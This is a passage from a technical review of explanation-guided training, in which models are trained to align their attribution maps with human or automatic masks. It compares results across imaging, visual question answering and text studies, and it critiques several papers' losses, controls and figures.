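Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, varied both the explained score and the penalty weight. They built seven yes-or-no tasks, one per condition, from VinDr-CXR, a collection of more than 18,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists have drawn boxes around abnormalities. Each task had about 1,000 to 3,000 positive images and as many negative ones. The network was a pretrained DenseNet-121 with one logit for "disease" (z_1) and one for "no disease" (z_0).

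They computed Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer for seven scores: z_1 alone, and the plain, absolute and squared differences between the two logits and between the two probabilities. The guidance loss applied only to positive images with boxes. Seven scores, four weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and seven diseases make 196 guided models. Counting an unguided baseline as an eighth option brings the total to 224, although the baseline has no guidance loss to weight.

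Accuracy was about the same for all the explained scores except the squared probability difference, which gave lower and less stable results. As the penalty weight increased, median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean fell slightly and the spread widened, so a strong penalty harmed some models. All the images came from one collection, and the study didn't test whether any model had stopped using a shortcut.

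The maps differed more. Faruqui and Dubey measured the share of total attribution inside the boxes, the share of the strongest half of the cells inside them, and coverage, the fraction of boxes in which at least 1% of the area belongs to that strongest half. The squared logit difference gave the most consistent results on all three measures, and z_1 alone did poorly on all of them. Larger weights raised the share of total attribution inside the boxes but lowered coverage, as the maps became concentrated in fewer boxes.

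The printed loss can't have produced these results by gradient descent. It scales the map to between 0 and 1, sets the top half of the cells to 1 and the rest to 0, and computes

$$L_{\text{guide}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i S_i M_i}{\sum_i S_i},$$

where S is the binary map. As in the four-cell example, this has no useful gradient. The paper doesn't resolve the problem: it describes no smooth threshold or straight-through estimator and gives no link to code. The results suggest that the code did something else. The printed loss is exactly 1 minus the share of the strongest cells inside the boxes, so a larger weight should have raised that share, but it fell. The share of total attribution rose instead, as it would if the code had used the continuous map.

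The comparison of scores has a similar problem. Faruqui and Dubey attribute the advantage of logits to the vanishing gradient of probabilities, and the advantage of squaring to a stronger penalty on large deviations. But each of these changes only multiplies the map by a positive number, which their scaling cancels. By the printed formulas, the seven scores therefore produce only three different maps: one for the plain differences of logits and of probabilities, one for the four absolute and squared differences, and one for z_1 alone. The first two differ only when the network misses the disease, because the absolute and squared scores then highlight evidence for "no disease", which the loss would push into the radiologists' boxes. The poor results of z_1 are thus easier to believe than the ranking of the other six scores. That ranking may reflect rounding, undocumented steps in the code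 or chance, since the total of 224 leaves only one run per combination.

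## Which choices raise accuracy on held-out distributions

Faruqui and Dubey tested their chest X-ray models on images from the same collection as the training images, where relying on a shortcut doesn't lower accuracy. Waterbirds-100 is a stricter test because the background matches the label in every training image but in only half of the test images.

### Waterbirds-100 with 48 boxes

Rao and colleagues guided their three ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds-100 with boxes on a random 1% of the training images (about 48). They compared the energy and L1 losses at the input and at the last layer, with λ = 0.05 throughout. They kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on validation images from the two training groups, so the selection did not favour networks that used the bird. Each guided figure below averages four runs (two random seeds, each with two sets of annotated images), and each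 baseline averages two. Accuracies are in percent, with the spread between runs.

| Network | Training | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unguided baseline | 39.6 ± 0.7 | 53.7 ± 2.1 | 39.6 |
| Standard | Energy, input | 42.4 ± 2.6 | 47.9 ± 3.5 | 42.4 |
| Standard | L1, input | 46.1 ± 4.4 | 51.1 ± 4.0 | 46.1 |
| Standard | Energy, last layer | 56.1 ± 7.0 | 60.7 ± 5.5 | 56.1 |
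| Standard | L1, last layer | 57.1 ± 2.9 | 55.4 ± 2.5 | 55.4 |
| X-DNN | Unguided baseline | 39.8 ± 0.7 | 38.6 ± 2.5 | 38.6 |
| X-DNN | Energy, input | 47.0 ± 9.1 | 49.2 ± 4.8 | 47.0 |
| X-DNN | L1, input | 40.4 ± 7.3 | 41.8 ± 3.8 | 40.4 |
| X-DNN | Energy, last layer | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 54.2 ± 3.2 | 42.5 |
| X-DNN | L1, last layer | 45.1 ± 4.0 | 42.8 ± 2.8 | 42.8 |
| B-cos | Unguided baseline | 37.2 ± 0.2 | 43.4 ± 2.4 | 37.2 |
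| B-cos | Energy, input | 40.4 ± 1.0 | 56.1 ± 4.0 | 40.4 |
| B-cos | L1, input | 37.0 ± 0.8 | 51.1 ± 1.9 | 37.0 |
| B-cos | Energy, last layer | 41.0 ± 2.1 | 53.1 ± 0.8 | 41.0 |
| B-cos | L1, last layer | 34.3 ± 3.2 | 49.4 ± 2.6 | 34.3 |

Accuracy on the two groups present in the training set stayed above 96% in every row.

Rao and colleagues call waterbirds on land the worst group, and B-cos gains more on it than the standard network does. With the energy loss, B-cos guided at the input rises from 43.4% to 56.1%, while the standard network guided at the last layer rises from 53.7% to 60.7%. But both networks start with lower accuracy on landbirds on water. The true lowest-group accuracy rises more for the standard network, by 16.5 points compared with 3.2 for B-cos. These lowest-group accuracies are found by averaging each group across runs and then taking the minimum. Taking the minimum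 within each run before averaging could lower the accuracies but not raise them.

With so few runs, only the large differences are informative. The standard network's 16.5-point gain is more than twice the spread, and L1 gained about as much at the same layer with a smaller spread, so last-layer guidance very probably helped there. The 7-point gain on waterbirds on land is much less certain. The runs also share seeds and annotated images, so they provide less evidence than four independent runs would. Even the best network classified only a little over half of the mismatched images correctly.

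### The same images with opposite masks

Rao and colleagues also trained networks to classify the background, using the area outside the box as the mask. The training labels are identical for both tasks, so this serves as a control. If guidance works through the content of the mask, answers on mismatched images should match the bird more often with a bird mask than with a background mask. The next table shows the percentage of answers that match the bird, calculated from the published group accuracies and averaged over the two mismatched groups.

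| Network and layer | Unguided | Energy, bird mask | Energy, background mask | L1, bird mask | L1, background mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, input | 47 | 45 | 48 | 49 | 51 |
| Standard, last layer | 47 | 58 | 42 | 56 | 46 |
| X-DNN, input | 39 | 48 | 34 | 41 | 39 |
| X-DNN, last layer | 39 | 48 | 36 | 44 | 39 |
| B-cos, input | 40 | 48 | 34 | 44 | 37 |
| B-cos, last layer | 40 | 47 | 35 | 42 | 37 |

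In five of the six configurations, swapping the mask under the energy loss changed the answers by 12 to 16 points in the right direction. The exception is the standard network guided at the input, where the bird mask produced slightly fewer bird-based answers than the background mask. Guidance there didn't steer the network at all, which fits the idea that its input-level maps are too noisy to train on. So the small rise in its lowest-group accuracy, from 39.6% to 42.4%, probably had nothing to do with the boxes.

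In the other five configurations, L1 changed the answers by only 2 to 10 points. This is some evidence that the energy loss changes the classifier more than L1 does, and doesn't just produce a higher energy share. However, both losses used the same λ, whereas Rao and colleagues had given L1 larger weights than energy on VOC, so L1's weight may have been too low.

### Six methods on small images

Input gradients did well in Friedrich and colleagues' comparison on DecoyMNIST and its clothing version, though they look like a poor choice for a standard ResNet-50. The comparison covered six methods. Four apply the same kind of penalty to different attribution maps: input gradients (Ross and colleagues' penalty), Grad-CAM, contextual decomposition, and influence functions, which use second-order derivatives. The fifth, HINT, rewards Grad-CAM attribution on the relevant region and doesn't penalise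 the rest. The sixth uses no guidance loss and adds counterexamples, which are copies of training images with the decoy altered.

Repeating the training with arbitrary masks showed how much of each gain depends on marking the right pixels. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to unguided networks that scored 78.9% on digits and 58.3% on clothing.

| Method | Digits, correct masks | Digits, arbitrary masks | Clothing, correct masks | Clothing, arbitrary masks |
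|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | +19.9 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM | +18.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +7.9 |
| Influence functions | +20.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | −37.3 |
| Contextual decomposition | +18.2 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +0.3 | +29.4 | −1.2 |

Every method works on digits, so only the clothing images separate them. On those, input gradients beat Grad-CAM by 11 points, the reverse of the pattern in Rao's standard network. One possible reason is that the network was small, so its input gradients were probably less noisy than those of a ResNet-50. Another is that the decoy was a tiny square and clothing fills more of the image than a digit does, so a coarse Grad-CAM cell may have covered both the decoy and the clothing.

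HINT failed on clothing, as we would expect from a loss that ignores everything outside the mask. A network can rely on the shirt and still use the square. The gains from contextual decomposition are hard to credit to the masks, since arbitrary masks gave 17.8 of the 18.2 points on digits. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the method fails this sanity check. Influence functions had the opposite weakness, as their performance collapsed when the masks were wrong. They also needed loss clipping to keep their gradients from exploding. On the skin-lesion photographs, where no method raised accuracy, they lowered it from 88.4% to 80.3%.

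Counterexamples nearly matched the best penalties without any attribution map. But they needed considerably more masks than the input-gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen.

### Plain gradients in visual question answering

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, compared attribution methods in networks that answer questions about pictures. A separate detector first finds the objects in a picture and describes each with a feature vector, so the attribution method gives one score per object. Ying et al. gave comparable computing budgets to plain gradients, expected gradients and several methods that remove objects and record the effect, including a differentiable version of SHAP. To their surprise, plain gradients worked best. They had dropped attention weights after early experiments suggested that supervising them didn't help.

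This result agrees with Heo and colleagues' finding that penalizing integrated gradients worked less well than penalizing plain gradients. But it may not carry over to pixels, because a score for a whole object is less affected by the noise that single-pixel scores have in a deep network.

For the held-out test, Ying and colleagues grouped questions by their first few words and split each group unevenly between training and testing, so that the usual answer to a type of question differed between the two. The next table gives the held-out accuracy, in percent, of the UpDn network on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks.

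| Added objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8 |
| Correct answers with random objects hidden (no masks) | 39.1 |
| Correct answers with irrelevant objects hidden | 40.9 |
| Uncertain answers with relevant objects hidden | 38.3 |
| Outside-only penalty on gradients | 38.9 |
| Cosine similarity between gradients and mask | 41.6 |
| All four mask-based objectives (VisFIS) | 43.8 |
| VisFIS with random masks | 33.3 |

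Cosine similarity added 4.8 points and the outside-only penalty added 2.1, slightly less than the gain from hiding random objects, which required no masks. The shortcut here is in the wording of the question, which a penalty on irrelevant objects doesn't address. Cosine similarity may have done better because rewarding attention to the relevant objects trains the network to use the picture.

The random-mask result shows that the full method's gain depends on correct masks, which the earlier study of random masks had put in doubt. VisFIS also improved on the unguided baseline by 3.1 points on GQA and 2.5 on VQA-HAT, two datasets with natural photographs. With LXMERT, a stronger network, the gain on CLEVR-XAI was only 1.1 points.

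### Classifying before aligning

*Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026), an honours thesis, reports by far the largest gain on Waterbirds-100. Its method, R4RR, guides a standard ResNet-50 at the last layer, using the class activation map for the true class. In a ResNet-50, this map is the same as Grad-CAM before its ReLU, up to a constant factor. The targets come from WeCLIP+, which combines CLIP with a second vision network to outline whatever is named in a text prompt, so nobody has to draw boxes.

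The loss first sets negative values to zero and scales the map to between 0 and 1, then turns it into a probability distribution over cells with a softmax:

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{A_i}}{\sum_j e^{A_j}}, \qquad L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

where P is the target map divided by its sum. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q. On the 3 × 3 grid from the comparison of loss forms, it is 0.74 for the map with one mask cell, 0.38 for the map that fills the mask and 0.48 for the map that also includes the shortcut. It therefore belongs with L1 and cosine, which reward filling the mask. The loss can't reach zero here, because after scaling no cell can have more than e, or about 2.7, times the probability of another.

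R4RR trains in two phases. On Waterbirds-100, the network trains on classification alone for the first 73 of 200 epochs, then on both losses with a fresh optimiser and a learning rate about eight times lower. The next table gives lowest-group accuracy in percent over five runs. GALS is Petryk and colleagues' method. The table uses its best version for each dataset, which penalises input gradients outside regions found by CLIP. AFR uses no maps and retrains the last layer with more weight on images that the network gets wrong. RedMeat is a set of food photographs with noisy training images and cleaner test images. In both RedMeat and DecoyMNIST, the groups are the classes.

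| Training | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-100 | DecoyMNIST | RedMeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided baseline | 71.2 ± 0.6 | 40.3 ± 5.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.0 ± 4.5 |
| AFR | 90.4 ± 1.1 | 38.4 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 58.2 ± 2.4 |
| GALS | 76.0 ± 1.9 | 57.2 ± 5.5 | 26.9 ± 22.8 | 57.0 ± 1.5 |
| R4RR | 87.1 ± 2.7 | 84.8 ± 1.0 | 95.8 ± 1.3 | 60.9 ± 3.4 |

AFR beats R4RR on the original Waterbirds, where the training set includes 240 mismatched images that AFR can give more weight to. It fails on Waterbirds-100, which has no mismatched training images. The Waterbirds-100 result is the clearest case for explanation-guided training in these results, because a mask supplies information that no reweighting of the images can. On RedMeat, the differences between the three methods are within the spread.

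The 44-point gain on Waterbirds-100 isn't comparable with Rao's 16.5. Yang had target maps for every training image and ran 50 trials per method, choosing settings by accuracy on validation images from all four groups. The DecoyMNIST result is more reassuring because it used the Waterbirds-100 settings without further search. CLIP's features don't explain the gain, because a linear classifier on them had a lowest-group accuracy of only 24.6% on Waterbirds-100.

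Yang then exchanged the parts of GALS and R4RR. These are the results for Waterbirds-100.

| Attribution map | Loss and schedule | Source of target maps | Lowest-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | GALS | CLIP | 57.2 ± 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM | GALS | CLIP | 39.1 ± 4.5 |
| Class activation map | R4RR | CLIP | 72.6 ± 2.0 |
| Input gradients | GALS | WeCLIP+ | 40.9 ± 9.4 |
| Class activation map | R4RR | WeCLIP+ | 84.8 ± 1.0 |

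The second and third rows use the same target maps and almost the same attribution map, yet they differ by 33 points. The loss, the schedule or the tuning must therefore matter more here than the attribution method. The schedule accounts for a good part of the gap. In Yang's experiments, R4RR reached 63.4% accuracy when trained with both losses from the start and 44.6% when alignment came first. On the original Waterbirds, joint training reached 65.9%, which is lower than the 71.2% reached without guidance.

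Tuning may explain some of the rest. For the Grad-CAM version of GALS, Yang searched only learning rates of 0.0005 and above for the pretrained layers, but the best rate for R4RR was about 0.00006. The search for input gradients did include rates that low, which also undermines the comparison in the first two rows, where input gradients beat Grad-CAM.

In Yang's explanation, the schedule lets classification give the network a stable representation, which alignment can then move away from the background. Friedrich and colleagues' results on DecoyMNIST and its clothing version are compatible with this. They switched guidance on after 50 epochs of ordinary training, when the networks already relied on the decoy, and all the methods except contextual decomposition and influence functions recovered. Late guidance can evidently undo a shortcut, at least in these datasets.

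The exchange gave a different result on RedMeat, where R4RR's loss and schedule with CLIP's maps reached only 51% to 52%, below the 57.0% of GALS. The better target maps were therefore essential on that dataset. R4RR still works with some bad maps, since lowest-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 fell by less than one percentage point when Yang inverted 15% of them.

### Moving to other photo collections

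Waterbirds and DecoyMNIST each have one artificial shortcut. VLCS and Terra Incognita have more natural distribution changes. VLCS combines four photo collections that share five classes, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. Researchers train on one collection or location and test on each of the other three, which gives 12 train-test pairs per benchmark.

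ALIGN, the method in *From Attribution to Action*, trains a ResNet-18 with a binary cross-entropy loss on its Grad-CAM maps. The masks come from a second small network, which learns to find regions sufficient for the classifier's prediction. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loss on a ResNet-50, but its mask is a greyscale copy of the image. It also adds adversarial training, which prepares the network for small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. The averages below are unweighted means over the 12 pairs, in percent.

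| Method | Benchmark | Unguided baseline | Guided | Pairs with lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | VLCS | 64.6 | 65.9 | 4 |
| ALIGN | Terra Incognita | 31.1 | 31.8 | 6 |
| Explanation-guided adversarial training | VLCS | 61.5 | 65.9 | 1 |

ALIGN's gains are small and uneven. On Terra Incognita, accuracy rose by 24 points for one pair and fell by 12 for another, and without the first pair the average change would be negative. ALIGN's average accuracy there was lower than that of three competing methods that use no masks, which averaged between 32.7% and 34.5%. The results are reversed when measured by AUC, with ALIGN gaining 5.7 points on Terra Incognita and losing 1.5 on VLCS.

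The paper tests ALIGN without its guidance loss only on images from the training collection. The figures for that version are identical to those for DRE, one of the three competitors, which keeps maps consistent across images and needs no mask. DRE's results on the other collections can therefore serve as the missing control. Compared with DRE, guidance raised accuracy by 1.7 points on VLCS and lowered it by 0.9 on Terra Incognita. Neither study reports the spread over repeated runs, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

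The 4.4-point gain in Chen and colleagues' study is larger and more consistent, but it comes from several changes at once. They too measured the effect of removing the guidance loss only on the training collection. An unmasked penalty on all input gradients gave about 2 of the 4.4 points. Their comparison with DRE and another competitor seems to contain copying errors, because for three pairs of collections, each of these two methods has the same accuracy to two decimals whichever collection was used for training.

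The most useful part of the study is a test that changes one thing at a time. The caption lists VOC2007 as the training dataset, but the numbers match those for the networks trained on Caltech101.

| Map and mask | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, greyscale | 38.2 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 41.3 |
| Finer-CAM, greyscale | 38.5 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients, greyscale | 35.8 | 42.4 | 50.9 | 43.1 |
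| SmoothGrad, greyscale | 40.5 | 44.5 | 50.2 | 45.1 |
| Grad-CAM, human masks | 40.2 | 45.4 | 56.8 | 47.5 |

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gave the highest accuracy of the attribution maps. This makes sense because noise is the main problem with input gradients in a ResNet-50. Replacing the greyscale masks with human ones raised accuracy by 6.2 points on average, more than any change of attribution map. The greyscale masks work surprisingly well, given that they mark bright pixels as relevant whether they show a dog or the sky.

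### Tested and untested combinations

The next table shows which pairings of map and loss have been compared with an unguided baseline on held-out accuracy. It leaves out losses that compare two maps with each other, such as eX2L, and Dembinsky and colleagues' benchmark of guidance objectives. A dash marks a pairing that none of the included studies tested this way.

| Map | Outside-only | L1 | Energy | Cosine | Cross-entropy or KL |
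|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Ross, Heo, Ghitu (R4), Friedrich, Ying | – | – | Ying | Chen (SmoothGrad) |
| Gradient times input, at the input | – | Rao | Rao | – | – |
| Gradient times input or Grad-CAM, later layer | Friedrich | Rao | Rao | – | Yang, Chen, ALIGN |
| Integrated gradients | Heo | Rao | Rao | – | Chen |
| B-cos explanation | – | Rao | Rao | – | – |
| Contextual decomposition or influence functions | Friedrich | – | – | – | – |
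| Relevance propagation in transformers | – | – | – | – | Elisha |
| Attention rollout | – | – | – | – | – |

Chefer and colleagues' RobustViT would fit best next to Elisha's Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning, although it uses squared errors in place of logarithms.

Even the filled cells are hard to compare, because few rows or columns come from a single experiment. All the held-out results for the energy loss come from Waterbirds-100, with one value of λ. Nobody has combined the energy loss with Yang's schedule, although the schedule made a difference of 21 points and the energy loss did at least as well as L1 in most of Rao's configurations. One experiment could settle much of this by training a standard ResNet-50 with every combination of two layers, the five losses and both schedules, and tuning λ for each combination on validation images that still contain the shortcut.

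## Why a better map need not mean a changed model

In their benchmark, Dembinsky and colleagues measured accuracy, reliance on the shortcut, plausibility and faithfulness in the same networks, and found that the four mostly did not improve together.

### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

Each image shows an item from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, pasted onto a CIFAR-10 photograph at a random size, angle and position. The network has to name the item. Each version of the dataset adds one shortcut: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a background whose class is paired with the item's class, or a colour tint over the whole image. In training, the shortcut matches the label with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. In the held-out test images, it matches 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes.

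They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet, with the item's outline as the mask. The objectives come from VisFIS. Invariance penalises input gradients outside the mask, and alignment maximises the cosine similarity between the gradient map and the mask. Object-only training, which Ying and colleagues call sufficiency, uses no map at all. It adds a second classification loss,

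$$L_{\text{guide}} = L_{\text{class}}\big(M \odot x + \bar M \odot \mu\big),$$

where μ is the dataset's average colour, so the network has to classify the item without its surroundings. A fourth objective covers the item and trains the network to give every class the same probability.

Object-only training raised held-out accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The penalties on the map raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although they raised the share of attribution inside the item by up to 14 points. Object-only training helped most against the square and strongly correlated backgrounds. It helped less against the tint, because an object-only image still contains a tinted item. Where the shortcut was weak or absent, no objective helped much. Combining all four objectives often lowered accuracy on images with the training shortcut and didn't reliably match the best single objective.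 The ViT showed the same pattern but had less room to improve.

A linear model with two classes shows how object-only images help. Let b be the evidence from the clothing and s the evidence from the shortcut, each +1 or −1, with

$$f = w_b\,b + w_s\,s.$$

If b and s agree in every training image and both weights start at zero, ordinary training keeps the weights equal. On a test image where b and s conflict, the output is then zero and the prediction is no better than chance. An object-only image sets s to zero, so its loss increases only w_b, and the prediction then follows the clothing when the two conflict. But nothing reduces w_s, so the shortcut still makes the network less confident in those cases.

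Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance directly by testing each network on images showing only the clothing item and images showing only the shortcut (the square), then subtracting the second accuracy from the first. The unguided ResNet-18 relied mainly on the square at all three correlation strengths. Object-only training shifted reliance towards the clothing more consistently than any other single objective. But this test favours object-only training, because the item-only test images have the same plain background as the extra training images. The held-out accuracy doesn't have this bias.

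According to the main text, Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ from five values using the held-out test images, which biases the accuracy gains upward (an appendix mentions validation data). If guidance had no effect and the five results varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of them would still beat the baseline by about 0.6 points on average, which matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8.

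On the other hand, the penalties on the map may have been too weak. The invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss. In those cases, Ross and colleagues' rule of matching the two terms would suggest a λ near 100, but λ never exceeded 1. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that small weights already changed the maps and larger ones added little, but behaviour could still change after the maps have levelled off. They also guided the networks only with plain input gradients. The benchmark therefore doesn't show what would happen with Grad-CAM, which did better than input-level maps in Rao and colleagues' standard ResNet-50, or with relevance propagation.

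### Which maps improve

After training, Dembinsky and colleagues computed six kinds of map for each network and measured the energy share on absolute values. The invariance loss optimises almost exactly this measure for plain gradients. The gains carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients. They were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Resolution may explain some of the difference, since occlusion used 12 × 12 pixel patches, and LIME and SHAP used irregular regions that needn't follow the item's outline. Even so, the maps that depend most directly on the model's behaviour improved least.

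The contrast is sharper in text. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to classify the sentiment of film-review excerpts. They added guidance through an L1 loss between the attribution map and the words marked as relevant, computing the map from last-layer attention, attention rollout or gradient times input. In joint training, the usual approach, they minimised the sum of the classification and guidance losses. In constrained training, they minimised the classification loss while keeping the guidance loss close to its lowest attainable value.

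The table gives the probability, in percent, that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. The ALTI and DecompX methods track the vectors passed between tokens as well as the attention weights. Ferreira and colleagues used them only for analysis. The last column is the average F1 over four other collections of reviews.

| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX | Held-out F1 |
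|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided baseline | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Joint, last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Joint, gradient times input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, last-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 88.1 |
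| Constrained, gradient times input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 82.0 |

Joint guidance of the last layer more than doubled the score for that layer's attention and barely changed most of the other scores. The penalty didn't reach earlier layers, so the network could keep using unmarked words there. Held-out F1 also rose slightly. Ferreira and colleagues found, across 15 runs, that this was mainly because guidance made it rarer for a network to generalise badly. Anyone who looked only at the guided map and F1 would have concluded instead that the model had learned to use the marked words.

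Constraining rollout also changed the other maps, including those of ALTI and DecompX. This is evidence that the networks mostly did not satisfy the penalty by lengthening their value vectors, which the rollout example showed was possible. But held-out F1 fell by 2 points with rollout and by 8 with gradient times input, so greater reliance on the marked words made these classifiers worse.

The masks probably contributed to that. A heuristic chose the marked words in the training set, and the target for rollout spread attention evenly over them. Keeping an L1 loss near its minimum therefore pushes the network to treat every marked word as equally important, which is stricter than requiring it to use the right words. Ferreira and colleagues tested one language model on one task. A looser bound, or a loss that doesn't require filling the mask, might do less harm.

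### A faithful map of a shortcut

The benchmark's faithfulness score combines two tests. One replaces the highest-scoring regions first, and the other replaces the lowest-scoring first. Let H_i be 1 if the prediction is unchanged after i steps of the highest-first test and 0 otherwise, and define K_i in the same way for the lowest-first test. Over n steps, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (K_i - H_i)\left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)^3.$$

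Suppose an image has four regions and the prediction depends only on the coloured square. If the map ranks the square first, the prediction changes at the first step of the highest-first test and only at the last step of the lowest-first test. The score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13, or 1.55. If guidance moves the map onto the clothing without changing the model, so that the square ranks last, the score falls to −1.55. A high score means the map describes the model correctly, even if the model uses a shortcut.

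This explains a seemingly contradictory result. With the square at a correlation of 0.95, the combined objective raised the ResNet-18's held-out accuracy, made the model rely more on the clothing and moved its maps onto the clothing, yet the faithfulness score fell for the different kinds of map. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that guidance changed the maps more than it changed the model.

That is plausible, but the score could also fall for a harmless reason. When the prediction depends on one small square, replacing that square changes it at once. Clothing covers more pixels, so the prediction may not change for several steps, even if the map ranks those pixels perfectly. Object-only training also lowered the score for all six kinds of map on the strongest background shortcut, although it improved accuracy and reliance there.

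### Better localisation on chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues found the same separation between maps and accuracy in their X-ray tasks with the hospital and direction shortcuts. Besides the two gradient penalties, they tried training only on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. They also tried activation matching, which shows the network both the full image and a shuffled version x̃ and penalises the difference between their hidden activations:

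$$L_{\text{guide}} = \|a(x) - a(\tilde x)\|_2.$$

The table gives the AUC on test images where the correlation is reversed, and the IoU between thresholded input gradients and the mask. Both are averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Hospital, AUC | Hospital, IoU | Direction, AUC | Direction, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided baseline | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty, logit difference | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
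| Gradient penalty, summed log-probabilities | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled surroundings only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

In the direction task, selecting the model with the best map would have meant choosing the one trained with the logit-difference penalty, whose AUC was no better than chance. Activation matching had the highest AUC, although its IoU was slightly worse than the baseline's.

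The two measures did rise together on a synthetic task, in which the network counted crosses and a small box in one corner revealed the answer. The mask in that task excluded the whole shortcut. In the hospital task, the mask was a circle that hid only the edges of the X-ray, so differences in contrast or equipment visible inside the circle could still identify the hospital. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods removes confounders within the mask, and caution that they used small medical datasets with very large shifts.

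Their results also show that object-only training can hurt performance. When the direction of the X-ray didn't correlate with the diagnosis, training only on images with shuffled surroundings lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50. Dembinsky and colleagues also kept the original images in training, which seems much safer.

### Meaningless masks

A gain in accuracy may be unrelated to what the masks contain. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this on questions about photographs, using a dataset whose most common answers differ between the training and test sets. They studied HINT, which trains a network so that its sensitivity to image regions matches a human ranking, and SCR, which penalises a network for being more sensitive to unimportant regions than to important ones.

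With human annotations, HINT raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and SCR raised it to 49.1%. Inverting the annotations, so that the networks learned to favour irrelevant regions, gave 48.0% and 49.2%. Random regions redrawn every epoch gave 48.1% and 49.2%. The networks trained on human, inverted and random regions also mostly got the same questions right and wrong.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation. Accuracy on the training questions fell by about 8 to 10 points with human annotations, which suggests that the networks partly lost their learned bias towards common answers. On a related dataset where the common answers stay the same, HINT and SCR lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

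They then replaced the annotations with a loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, and reached 48.9% by applying it to only 1% of the data. For an answer that is correct with probability q, the sum of the ordinary loss and this one is lowest at a score of q/2. If the added loss were applied to every question and training reached its optimum, it would halve all the scores without changing their order. The benefit must therefore come from disturbing the path of training.

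Reich and Schultz (2024) object in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that such tests are unfair to guidance. The image features given to these networks often lack the information needed to answer the question, so even a correct annotation may mark features that don't help. Once they corrected for this, the methods became much more effective. VisFIS also needed correct masks. Shrestha's finding therefore holds for HINT and SCR on that data, but other methods must be tested separately.

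In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) guided the attention of the language models BERT and DeBERTa towards words that people had marked or, as a control, towards the same number of random words, avoiding the marked ones where possible. On ordinary data, guidance towards random words often helped as much as guidance towards marked words, especially with only 100 or 200 training examples. SHAP maps barely changed under guidance.

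One experiment tested whether guidance acts as noise by training networks on shuffled labels, which they can only memorise. The unguided networks began to overfit after roughly 70 to 100 steps. Guidance with either human or random words prevented this, and the two loss curves looked much alike.

The outcome changed when a strong shortcut was planted in 500 film reviews. In a given share of the reviews, sentences in positive reviews ended with exclamation marks and those in negative reviews with question marks. The table shows BERT's F1 with a squared-error loss on attention, averaged over three runs. In the flipped reviews, the punctuation indicates the wrong sentiment.

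| Training reviews with the shortcut | Test reviews | Unguided | Random words | Human-marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unmodified | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25% | Flipped | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 50% | Unmodified | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 50% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | Unmodified | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 75% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

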